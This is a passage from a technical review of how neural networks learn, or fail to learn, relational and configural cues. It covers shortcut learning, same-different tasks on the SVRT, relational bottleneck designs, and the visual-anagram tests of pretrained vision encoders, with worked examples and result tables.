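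The kernel argument supports the inference about nesting. Hermann and colleagues approximate the ReLU kernel as proportional to (1 + u)², where u is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. If each input consists of d independent values of +1 or −1, expanding the square gives an eigenvalue proportional to 2/d for a single value and 2/d² for the product of two, which is their exclusive-or. The network therefore learns a single cue d times as fast as an exclusive-or. With 50 values, 91% of the error on the exclusive-or remains when the error on the single cue has fallen to 1%. Real networks can learn the exclusive-or faster than this predicts, because their kernels change as hidden units become sensitive to it.

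An earlier experiment put a configural cue in competition with an easier one. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs contained a feature that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained one that required an exclusive-or. The harder feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, but the network relied more on the easy feature when that feature's predictivity was only 0.8.

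Hermann and Lampinen could decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer even when it was useless for the task, but they could reliably decode the harder feature, an exclusive-or, only when the network was using it. Some remedies for shortcuts retrain only the last layer, on the assumption that the network has learned both features, so here they would have little information about the exclusive-or to use.

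In the grid game, one cue that may have competed with the words was the reserved cells, which sometimes revealed the agent's role. A rule based on these cells would have a predictivity of only about 0.71, compared with 1 for the words, but the words were probably much less available.

### Memorizing the scene

A network can also memorize individual scenes, as the word-block agent apparently did. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that memorization is especially harmful when combined with a shortcut. The network fits the shortcut to most of the data and memorizes the exceptions, which can reduce the training loss to zero and leave no training signal for learning the general rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network could not do this because it was trained on fresh examples at every step. With a fixed training set, a network can memorize the exceptions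 from which it might otherwise have learned the pair.

Random noise may strengthen the bias towards the easier cue. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the answer. The networks learned the colour quickly and the shape of the digit later. Adding pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 increased the bias towards colour, even though the noise carried no information about the answer. Smaller training batches reduced the bias. Pennisi and colleagues tried to prevent memorization by adding pixel noise with the same standard deviation, which may have hindered their agent in a similar way.

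Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which solution a network will learn from the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. Apart from a part that is the same for every solution, the description has a length of

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L and a large D, so it tends to win when data are scarce.

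Suppose a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes 0.47 bits per example, so the rule gives the shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this happens after about 12,400 examples. The same comparison applies to memorization. Storing equally likely yes-or-no answers takes one bit per answer, so memorizing fewer than 1,000 of them takes fewer bits than a 1,000-bit rule.

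The networks that Marty and colleagues trained on images of coloured digits switched features in the order the theory predicts. But more data did not always favour the intended rule. The images also contained small watermarks that revealed their source, and a network with enough data can learn to use these too, although they don't help with images from a new source.

The number of bits in L has to reflect how hard the solution is for a network to learn. Identifying one pair among 50 inputs takes only about 5 bits more than identifying one input. After about ten examples, an ideal compressor would therefore abandon a single cue that is right 90% of the time, far sooner than a network trained by gradient descent would. Marty and colleagues address this with *prequential coding*, which trains the network on a growing set of examples and adds up the bits needed to encode each new answer using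 the network's predictions. A rule that the network learns slowly then has a long description, even if a person could state it in a sentence.

### Is availability a circular explanation?

If a cue counts as available only because networks end up using it, then its availability can't explain why they use it. The idea that networks prefer "simple" features has the same problem. Paren lists several competing definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the size of the smallest model that can learn the feature, and how well a linear probe can decode it before training. He expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. In his own experiments, he measured simplicity by the number of inputs to a parity function, which he could set in advance.

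Hermann and Lampinen measured how easily features could be decoded from untrained networks. They used images of shapes with various colours and textures and two convolutional designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two features predicted the answer equally well. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as for decodability before training. In some layers, the less favoured feature was harder to decode than before training. There were only two comparisons, but the order was the same in both designs.

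Lim and colleagues measure availability by how closely a set of answers aligns with the kernel's largest eigenfunctions. When they put a patch in the corner of images of digits, its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7. They also found that shortcuts were more available than the true answers in photographs of birds and faces. That comparison is less convincing as a reply to the objection, because they had identified the shortcuts from a trained network's predictions.

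A similar measurement would be useful in the grid game. Pennisi and colleagues could not decode the role from an untrained encoder when the words indicated it, but they report no such test for the coloured marker. If the role were much easier to decode from the marker, availability would have predicted their result before training.

### When the cue is not what it seems

A preference between cues can also depend on features people would not think to name. Di Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went to the gem, as though it had learned the goal's colour and ignored its shape.

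Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in smaller mazes, which allowed them to train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes. The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem.

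A computer stores an image in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either of those two channels alone, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that uses the green channel can still detect a green line but not a red one, so when it has to choose between a red line and the gem, it goes to the gem.

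To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channel therefore explains much of the apparent preference for colour over shape, but not all of it.

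Rare seeds also produced unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A result from one training run, including the single successful run with word blocks and extra objects, can therefore be misleading. In these mazes colour and shape belonged to a single object, so the study does not test arrangements. It is still relevant to the grid game, where the two markers differed in colour and shape, so an agent could have used a single colour channel to tell them apart.

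### Putting the cues in conflict

Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a *cue-conflict test*, which makes two cues point to different answers. The best-known test of this kind, by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly used shape. Kim et al. (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the test's 1,280 images do not separate the two cues cleanly.

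*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture images preserve colours and parts of outlines. The texture also covers a large area, which strengthens its signal in a network that sums evidence over the whole image. So the supposed preference for texture could be partly due to the area it covers.

Even a well-designed test with conflicting cues shows only which cue dominates when the two disagree. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes, a network may also encode the other cue and use it whenever the dominant one is absent. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore uses four sets of test images: one where the cues agree, one where they conflict, and two that each have one weak or missing cue.

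The same design would work for the grid game. An agent could train with the marker and the words on the screen together, then play levels where they disagree or where one is missing. If it followed the marker when the two disagreed but played well with the words alone, it would have learned both cues. If it failed with the words alone, the marker might have prevented it from learning them. Training another agent with only the words would show whether they can be learned without the marker present.

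*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task where matching single objects and matching a relation lead to different answers. The researchers gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, two sample pictures labelled with a made-up word. Each picture showed a row of objects in a pattern, such as small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two new pictures the word also applied to. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern. Young children tend to match objects in such tasks at first and shift towards relations as they grow up.

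The table shows how often five models chose the relation when they answered directly and when they first reasoned step by step. Newer models have since replaced these five.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |

Larger models also chose the relation more often within families of open models. In the Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. The 14-billion-weight version of InternVL3 chose the relation 10% of the time when each picture had two objects and 83% of the time when each had twenty. Small random variations in colour and size made models choose the relation less often. The effects of object number and random variation would both make sense if a model's choice depends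 on how available the relation is, but the experiment did not measure availability.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared how the open models represented the pictures. Pictures with the same objects had similar representations in early layers, and pictures with the same pattern had similar representations in late layers. Changing the activity of particular attention heads moved the models' choices towards the object or the relation. The models had therefore encoded both cues, and a direct answer depended on which one had more influence.

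Neither choice is wrong in this task, so the percentages measure preference rather than ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the relation after reasoning step by step, so it could clearly use that cue. The conflict also arose only after training, when the models could already represent both cues. In the exclusive-or experiments, by contrast, the easier cue interfered with learning the harder one.

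## Same and different: relations that must hold for new objects

Even without an easier cue, a network may not learn a relation, because it can store each familiar arrangement as a separate pattern. Stored patterns would be enough to read the rules in the grid game, since the role depends on only four rows of word blocks, all of which the agent saw in training. A network cannot rely on stored patterns to decide whether two unfamiliar objects are the same.

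Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, distinguish perceptual concepts such as "cup", which can apply to a single object, from relational concepts such as "similar cups", which need at least two. A network can recognize a cup by features that most cups share, but pairs of identical objects share no such features, because any object can be half of a pair. As *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains, a network has to represent each object separately and base its answer on how the two representations relate.

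### How stored patterns multiply

Suppose that two objects stand in two fixed cells and that each can be any of k kinds. There are k² possible pictures, and k of them show a matching pair. If the objects can stand anywhere on a six-by-six grid, the number of pictures is 630 times as large, because there are 630 ways to choose two of the 36 cells. A third object increases it much further:

| Kinds of object | Two fixed cells | Two objects anywhere | Three objects anywhere |
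|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,520 | 57,120 |
| 10 | 100 | 63,000 | 7.1 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.3 million | 7.1 billion |

With 100 kinds of object, a network that stored whole pictures would need millions of entries, and none would cover the 101st kind. The rule for "same" does not get longer as more kinds of object are added.

A convolutional network can use fewer patterns if it stores arrangements instead of pictures. A filter that compares one cell with the cell three to its right works for any such pair on the grid. The grid's 630 pairs of cells have only 60 different displacements, so 60 such comparisons would cover every pair for any kind of object.

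### The first results

The usual test of visual relations is the *Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test* (SVRT), which François Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In each of its 23 problems, a learner sorts images of closed black curves into two groups by an unstated rule. Problem 1 depends on whether two curves are identical apart from their position, and problem 9 depends on whether the largest of three shapes is between the other two.

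Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained nine small convolutional networks on each problem and kept the best result. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well but did worse on the same-different ones. On problem 20, where one shape can be a mirror image of the other, the best network was not clearly above chance after a million examples, whereas people had needed about six on average.

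The SVRT problems differ in more than their rules, so the researchers built a second test in which both tasks used exactly the same images. Each image contained small square patterns of black and white pixels. In the spatial task, the network had to classify the patterns as arranged more horizontally or more vertically. In the same-different task, it had to detect whether any two were identical. The researchers varied the size of the patterns, the size of the image and the number of patterns. In each condition, they trained a four-layer network ten times on 20 million images.

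The network learned the spatial task almost immediately in every run. In the same-different task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance when the image was wider than 60 pixels. More patterns per image also reduced final accuracy. Larger patterns made little difference, even though the number of possible patterns grows from 512 at 3 × 3 pixels to about 563 trillion at 7 × 7. The network therefore cannot have been memorizing individual patterns.

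Ricci and colleagues suggest that it learned *subtraction templates*, filters with a positive and a negative region that cancel out when both regions contain the same thing. Such a template works for unfamiliar objects, but only at one displacement. For two patterns of 4 × 4 pixels that do not overlap, the number of displacements is:

| Width of the image | Displacements |
|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 1,380 |
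| 60 pixels | 6,360 |
| 180 pixels | 62,280 |

This growth is roughly quadratic in the width, not exponential as Ricci and colleagues describe. But the network had only 64 filters in its last convolutional layer, so even 6,360 displacements would be a lot to cover. The templates are a hypothesis based on the pattern of failures. Limited capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because wider and deeper networks more often failed to learn, although they reached higher accuracy when they did. Their failures look more like trouble starting to learn, as one would expect if the early learning signal is weak.

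The researchers concluded that networks may need attention or another way to group pixels into objects. *Not-So-CLEVR*, a longer paper by the same team that year, found that the same-different task became easy when each object had its own input channel.

### Deeper networks and a fairer comparison

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) replied that the earlier networks had been unusually small. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reached high accuracy on all 23 SVRT problems with only 28,000 images per problem. With 1,000 images, it still did worse on the same-different problems than on the others.

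Funke and colleagues also questioned the comparison between networks and people, who have had a lifetime of visual experience before they see their first SVRT problem. A person who learns the rule from six examples may already know how to compare objects and only need to discover that the comparison is relevant. They also argued that the success of a network with attention shows that attention is sufficient for the task, not that it is necessary.

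In the published version of their review, Stabinger and colleagues point out that people showed no clear difference between the two groups of problems. They infer that same-different relations are especially hard for convolutional networks, not hard in general. However, lifelong experience could also explain why people find both groups easy.

Stabinger and colleagues also describe a method that learned many same-different problems from 20 images each. It first used a Fourier transform to measure the strengths of the repeating patterns in each image. Two identical shapes produce peaks in these strengths, so the learner does not have to compare the objects itself.

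The number of training examples matters a great deal. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, trained residual networks with 18, 50 and 152 layers on between 500 and 120,000 images per problem. The 50-layer network did well on seven spatial problems with 500 images each, but it needed 120,000 for problem 21, in which one shape may be a moved, rotated and resized copy of the other. Adding attention helped most on problems like this one.

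Vaishnav and colleagues grouped the problems by how the networks performed and found the same split between spatial and same-different tasks, with a finer division by how many relations each rule combined. One problem with four identical or different shapes fell into the spatial group. The researchers suspect the networks recognized the overall layout, which looked like a square when the shapes were identical and a trapezoid when they were not.

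Funke and colleagues found another unexpected shortcut when they trained networks to tell closed outlines from open ones. A network that could use only patches of 33 × 33 pixels scored almost 90%, although the task seems to require following the whole line. The loose end of a short line segment was enough to identify many open outlines. A high score on a task that looks relational can therefore come from a single local feature.

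### New kinds of shape

The SVRT test images contain new curves, but the same procedure generates both the training and test images. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, therefore created nine other families of shapes, including polygons, filled shapes, coloured shapes and arrows. They scored the networks by the probability that a randomly chosen "same" pair gets a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" pair. This measure does not depend on the threshold for answering "same", and chance is 0.5.

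After training on the original curves, ResNet-50 scored above 0.8 on regular, irregular and open polygons, which look most like those curves. It scored 0.7 or less on coloured shapes, filled shapes, arrows and a family called "lines". Training on every family except the one being tested improved the results, but all the models still did poorly on lines.

Unfamiliar pixels cannot explain all of these failures. Puebla and Bowers also trained networks to say whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one. The networks did this almost perfectly even on four further families they had never seen, so they could locate the objects. On the same images, their same-different scores were poor for three families and only acceptable for the fourth. In most of the errors, the networks called different objects the same.

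In the hardest families, different shapes have the same parts in different arrangements. A shape in the "lines" family consists of two open squares joined at one side or the other. Different arrows differ in which way their heads are turned, and in the "scrambled" family one shape consists of displaced pieces of the other. A network that compared only the parts would classify all these pairs as the same. If the networks did this, it would explain the direction of their errors, and these families would test a configural comparison within each object as well as a relation between objects. It would not explain every failure, because the networks also did poorly on straight lines that differed only in length.

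Puebla and Bowers then separated the objects in advance and passed them through two copies of the same network. When they trained this system on irregular polygons, it still did poorly on lines and scrambled shapes. When they trained it on all the earlier families, it achieved excellent results on one of the four new families that had been difficult before. Separating the objects helped, but the networks still did not generalize to every family.

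In a Nautilus article, Puebla said it was "very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. Funke agreed that the networks had not generalized the concept but warned against concluding that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it.

### Pretrained transformers

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, obtained much better results with a Vision Transformer pretrained by *CLIP*, a method that trains a model to match images with their captions. They continued training it on same-different pairs from one of four families and tested it on all four, always with new objects:

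| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographed objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The squiggles, closed curves like those of the SVRT, were the most useful training set. Like the handwritten characters, they have no colour or texture to compare, so a network has to compare shapes. On the textured shapes and photographed objects, it can succeed by comparing colours or textures, which is easier but doesn't work for squiggles and characters. The table shows that cues compete even when both are relations.

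Without pretraining, both this transformer and ResNet-50 stayed at chance on squiggles after training on 6,400 images. Before the pretrained transformer had any same-different training, a linear probe of its features scored between 80% and 100% on new objects of the same family, so pretraining had already made sameness fairly easy to extract. Luck also affected the result, since one of the five runs trained on squiggles did much worse than the other four on the remaining families.

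Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, replied that Tartaglini and colleagues had left out four of the hardest families. In their test on 13 new families, a CLIP transformer trained on the original curves averaged 72.7%, and ResNet-50 averaged 68.9%. The two experiments differed in method. For example, Tartaglini and colleagues thickened the curves to three pixels because thinner ones were hard to see at the size they used.

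Puebla and Bowers also tested tasks that require comparing relations. In *second-order same-different*, the network decides whether two pairs show the same relation, so a pair of identical objects and a pair of different objects count as a mismatch. In *relational match-to-sample*, it chooses which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third. The table gives average accuracy on the 13 new families, where chance is 50%. The last column shows results for GAMR, a network that shifts its attention around the image and stores what it finds in memory.

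| Task | ResNet-50 | CLIP transformer | GAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the matching object | 65% | 72% | 81% |
| Same or different | 69% | 73% | 80% |
| Second-order same-different | 66% | 72% | 72% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 63% | 71% | 69% |

GAMR lost most of its advantage on the two tasks that required comparing relations. Two other models in the study never learned either task, even on familiar shapes.

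### Changing only the training method

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the small convolutional networks from the 2018 experiments on the original curves and the nine families that Puebla and Bowers introduced in 2022. With ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers averaged close to 50% accuracy, even on new images from those same families.

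They then used *meta-learning*, which trains a network's starting weights so that a little further training works well. Their method, MAML, divides the data into *episodes*. Each episode contains four to ten labelled images for practice (the *support set*) and three others for evaluation (the *query set*), all from one family of shapes.

In the *inner loop*, a temporary copy of the network practises on the support set. If θ stands for the starting weights, the copy's weights after one step are

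φ = θ − α ∇L_support(θ).

In the *outer loop*, the method measures the copy's error on the query set and changes the starting weights to reduce that error:

θ ← θ − β ∇L_query(φ).

The second gradient is taken with respect to θ, so it accounts for how the starting weights affect the practice step. The copy is then discarded, and the next episode begins from the new θ. Gupta and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 for α and a slower rate of 0.0001 for β. (Their outer loop also used Adam, a method that adapts the step for each weight.)

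Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the images it has just processed, even by memorizing them. In meta-learning, memorizing the support images reduces the loss only if it also helps with the query images. Gupta and colleagues think this encourages the network to rely on sameness, which is useful for both sets, rather than on details of particular shapes.

The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten families, while the two-layer network remained at chance on most of them. Both training methods used the same set of roughly 100,000 images, with 1,000 episodes per family. The researchers then left each family out of training in turn. The six-layer network scored about 95% or more on seven of the held-out families. It scored lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but was still above chance on lines, its worst family.

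This is strong evidence that the design of a small convolutional network does not prevent it from learning a fairly general version of "same", but weaker evidence that the network can apply it to new shapes without practice. If the test episodes had the same form as the training episodes, the network was trained on four to ten labelled examples of the new family before the test, an advantage the networks of Puebla and Bowers did not have. The three difficult families are also the ones in which the "different" pairs contain the same parts in different arrangements, so meta-learning reduced the difficulty of telling such pairs apart without removing it.

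The grid game could use a similar split, with the goal in one set of cells in the support levels and in a different set in the query levels. Memorizing the first set would then do little to reduce the loss on the query levels.

### Comparing every pair

Other researchers changed the network's design. In a *relation network*, which Adam Santoro and colleagues introduced in 2017, one small network g processes every pair of items, and a second network f turns the sum of the results into an answer:

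answer = f(Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ)).

Because g has the same weights for every pair, it does not have to learn a separate comparison for each arrangement. But in images, the items oᵢ are usually positions in a feature map, not objects. A position may contain half an object, several objects or only background. An 8 × 8 map has 64 positions and 4,096 ordered pairs, and doubling its width and height multiplies the number of pairs by 16.

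Puebla and Bowers tested relation networks in 2022 and found that they often did better than ResNet-50 on new families of images. But after training on the original curves, the relation networks still did poorly on coloured shapes, arrows and lines. One possible reason is that the network's pairwise function, g, receives the features of both items, so it can learn to respond to particular objects instead of comparing them.

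### The relational bottleneck

A *relational bottleneck* prevents this by passing only comparisons to the later layers. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, name three designs that use one. ESBN keeps its memory of objects separate from its memory of relations. CoRelNet reduces the input to a matrix of similarities. An Abstractor uses attention that mixes learned symbols according to comparisons between objects, without passing on the objects' own features.

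CoRelNet's matrix is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that an encoder turns each object into two numbers, with (1, 0) for a circle and (0.6, 0.8) for a star. The similarity of two objects is their *dot product*, which multiplies the numbers in matching places and adds the results. For a circle and a star, it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. A row of circle, star, circle gives this matrix:

| | Circle | Star | Circle |
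|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Star | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Circle | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If we replace the circles with keys, encoded as (0, 1), and the star with a boat, encoded as (0.8, 0.6), the matrix stays the same. A key and a boat have a similarity of 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and each object has a similarity of 1 with itself. The later layers therefore have to give the same answer, even if the network has never seen a key or a boat.

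The example works because each pair of numbers has a length of 1, so identical objects always have a similarity of 1. If the circle were (2, 0), its similarity with itself would be 4. The encoder must also give copies of an object the same numbers wherever they appear, and give different objects clearly different numbers. If it encodes a shape and its mirror image almost identically, their similarity might be 0.99, and the later layers could easily treat them as the same object. A relational bottleneck therefore relies on the encoder to solve part of the problem.

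Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2021 that ESBN generalized rules such as same-different to unseen icons. But Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, found that it stayed at chance on SVRT problem 1. It learned the task only when they showed it the two objects one at a time, each in the centre of its own image. In their 2024 paper, they argue that ESBN's original success came from a shortcut in the set of icons.

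The restriction can also discard information that other tasks need, since a matrix of similarities does not show what the objects are. Later designs keep an ordinary stream of features alongside the relational one. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), one such transformer needed far less data on purely relational tasks. In predicting web text, it reduced *perplexity*, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, only from 16.94 to 16.09, and by less in larger models.

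### Finding the objects first

All of these comparisons require the image to be divided into objects first. A common way to do this without labels is *slot attention*. The network starts with a fixed number of *slots*, each a list of numbers meant to describe one object or the background. At every position in the image, a standard formula called the softmax divides the features among the slots according to how well each slot matches them. If three slots have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of that position and the others get about 11% each. The network then updates each slot using its share of the features, and repeats the process a few times. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, and the network is trained to reduce the errors in the redrawn image.

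In 2023, Webb and colleagues combined slot attention with a relational bottleneck. Their model takes the dot product of two objects' features, adds information about the objects' positions, and passes the result to a transformer. When Puebla and Bowers tested it in 2024, it averaged 73.9% on the same-different task with new families. On relational match-to-sample it averaged 62.5%, about the same as ResNet-50.

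Attribution maps suggested that this model and most of the others built around objects focused on the objects, even in unfamiliar families, so failure to find the objects is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The models may instead have represented the objects in a way that left out the relevant differences, or failed to use those representations properly.

Eren and colleagues address two further weaknesses of such designs. First, the number of slots is fixed, so some remain empty when an image contains few objects. Their model removes the slots that attract little attention and sorts the rest by position. Second, dot products measure degrees of similarity, whereas a rule such as "same" needs a yes or no. The model converts each number in a slot into a row of bits that show which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for example, 0.5 becomes 1100. A single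 set of look-up tables then compares the bits of every pair of objects. Eren and colleagues report results competitive with the best existing models on several reasoning tasks, with up to 52% fewer adjustable weights.

### Left, right and number

The same difficulty can arise with relations other than sameness. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) includes a test of a very small model with one layer each for images and text. The model recognized single objects but scored zero when matching pictures of new pairs with the right description. It could tell which two objects were present but not which was on the left. Practical models have far more layers, so this result shows only that a model can recognize objects without knowing how they are related.

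Some relations are also harder than others for much larger models. Minegishi and colleagues repeated their matching test with sample pictures that had only the number of objects in common, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. Three leading models had always chosen the relation when it was a pattern of sizes or colours, but they did not always choose it when it was number. In three families of open models, the larger version chose the shared number more often than the smaller one, by 30, 46 and 73 percentage points.

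## Whether pretrained vision models register arrangement

Pennisi and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch, but many agents now start from a pretrained one. Developers often freeze its weights, and the policy can then follow a rule about arrangement only if the encoder already preserves the arrangement.

### Texture and rearranged silhouettes

Early evidence suggested that pretrained vision encoders retain little information about arrangement. In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues argued in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that networks trained on ImageNet make little use of an object's overall form. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* recounts that the networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its surface, and that they could not recognize outline drawings at all. They did better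 with filled silhouettes, though still far worse than people, so they must have had some information about form.

Baker and James Elder tested arrangement more directly in 2022. They cut silhouettes of animals across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. The resulting bear still has a bear's legs and snout, but in the wrong places. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not help. Elder suspected that networks would have to train on other tasks besides naming an object's category.

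A network that ignores the damage may be unable to detect it, or may not need to because the legs and snout are enough to identify the animal. To find out whether a network can detect such damage, researchers need pictures in which the parts alone do not give the answer.

### Two animals from the same sixteen patches

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) created pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 square patches in two different orders. For example, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

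The researchers made the pairs with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. At every step the model estimated the noise twice, once for the current picture with a prompt for a wolf, and once for the same picture with its patches rearranged and a prompt for an elephant. The researchers returned the second estimate to the original order and combined the two before removing any noise. Over many steps, the patches came to form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. Every prompt asked for black paint on a grey background, so that texture would not reveal the animal.

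Nine animals give 72 ordered pairs, and therefore 144 images. A model earns credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. If x and x′ are the two images in a pair, y and y′ the right answers and f the model, the *Configural Shape Score* is

CSS = (1/N) Σ 1[f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′],

where N is the number of pairs and the bracket counts as 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing among nine animals scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. A model that ignored the order of the patches entirely would give both images the same answer and score zero.

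For a human reference, people saw each image for three quarters of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and picked one of nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues then tested 86 pretrained models. The best came close to the human score, while others were barely above chance. The table shows some of the models:

| Model | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Labelled photographs, 33-pixel windows only | 61.3% | 5.5% |
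| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs | not listed | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled images | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The two models called ViT-B/16 are Vision Transformers of the same size with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but one solved 17 of the 72 pairs and the other solved 56. Accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether an encoder registers arrangement. BagNet cannot combine information from distant parts of an image, yet it classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly, so a network can do well on such photographs without learning how the parts fit together.

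Because a model must get both images right, the gap looks larger than it might on single images. If a model's successes on the two images were independent, it would score 23.6% by recognizing 49% of single images, and 77.8% by recognizing 88%. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) says in its abstract that models trained on labels "fail" this test. That word is too strong for the first ViT-B/16, which scored about 19 times the chance level.

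A low score could also come from trouble with the unusual painted style. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram images. This rules out a complete failure on the style, but some models may still handle it better than others. The small number of pairs is less of a concern, because scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated with the original scores at 0.99.

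### Why shape bias is a poor substitute

The older measure of a network's use of shape is its *shape bias*, or how often it chooses the shape over the texture in the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues. But this number rises whenever the network uses texture less, even if it has learned nothing more about shape. To reduce this problem, Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version,

√(S / (S + T)) × √(S / all trials),

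where S and T are the numbers of decisions that correctly match the shape and the texture. Suppose a network makes one correct shape decision in 1,200 trials and no correct texture decisions. Its ordinary shape bias is 100%, but its corrected bias is only about 3%.

Even the corrected measure can be misleading. Removing the conflicting texture from the background, while leaving the object unchanged, substantially raised shape bias across the models. The gain was about as large as the one from training on stylized images, in which an object's texture no longer indicates what it is.

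Training on stylized images, *adversarial training* (training on images with small changes designed to fool the network), and keeping only the most active units in each layer all raise shape bias, but they did little or nothing for the Configural Shape Score. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Taking away an easier cue evidently does not ensure that a network learns the harder one. Removing texture shortcuts from agents' training images may therefore leave them just as poor at reading an arrangement.

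### Where a model combines the parts

In a Vision Transformer, image patches exchange information only through attention, so researchers can test which exchanges matter by blocking them. Doshi and colleagues did this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into 256 patches. They restricted attention in one layer at a time, allowing each patch to attend either only to patches within one or two steps of it or only to patches farther away.

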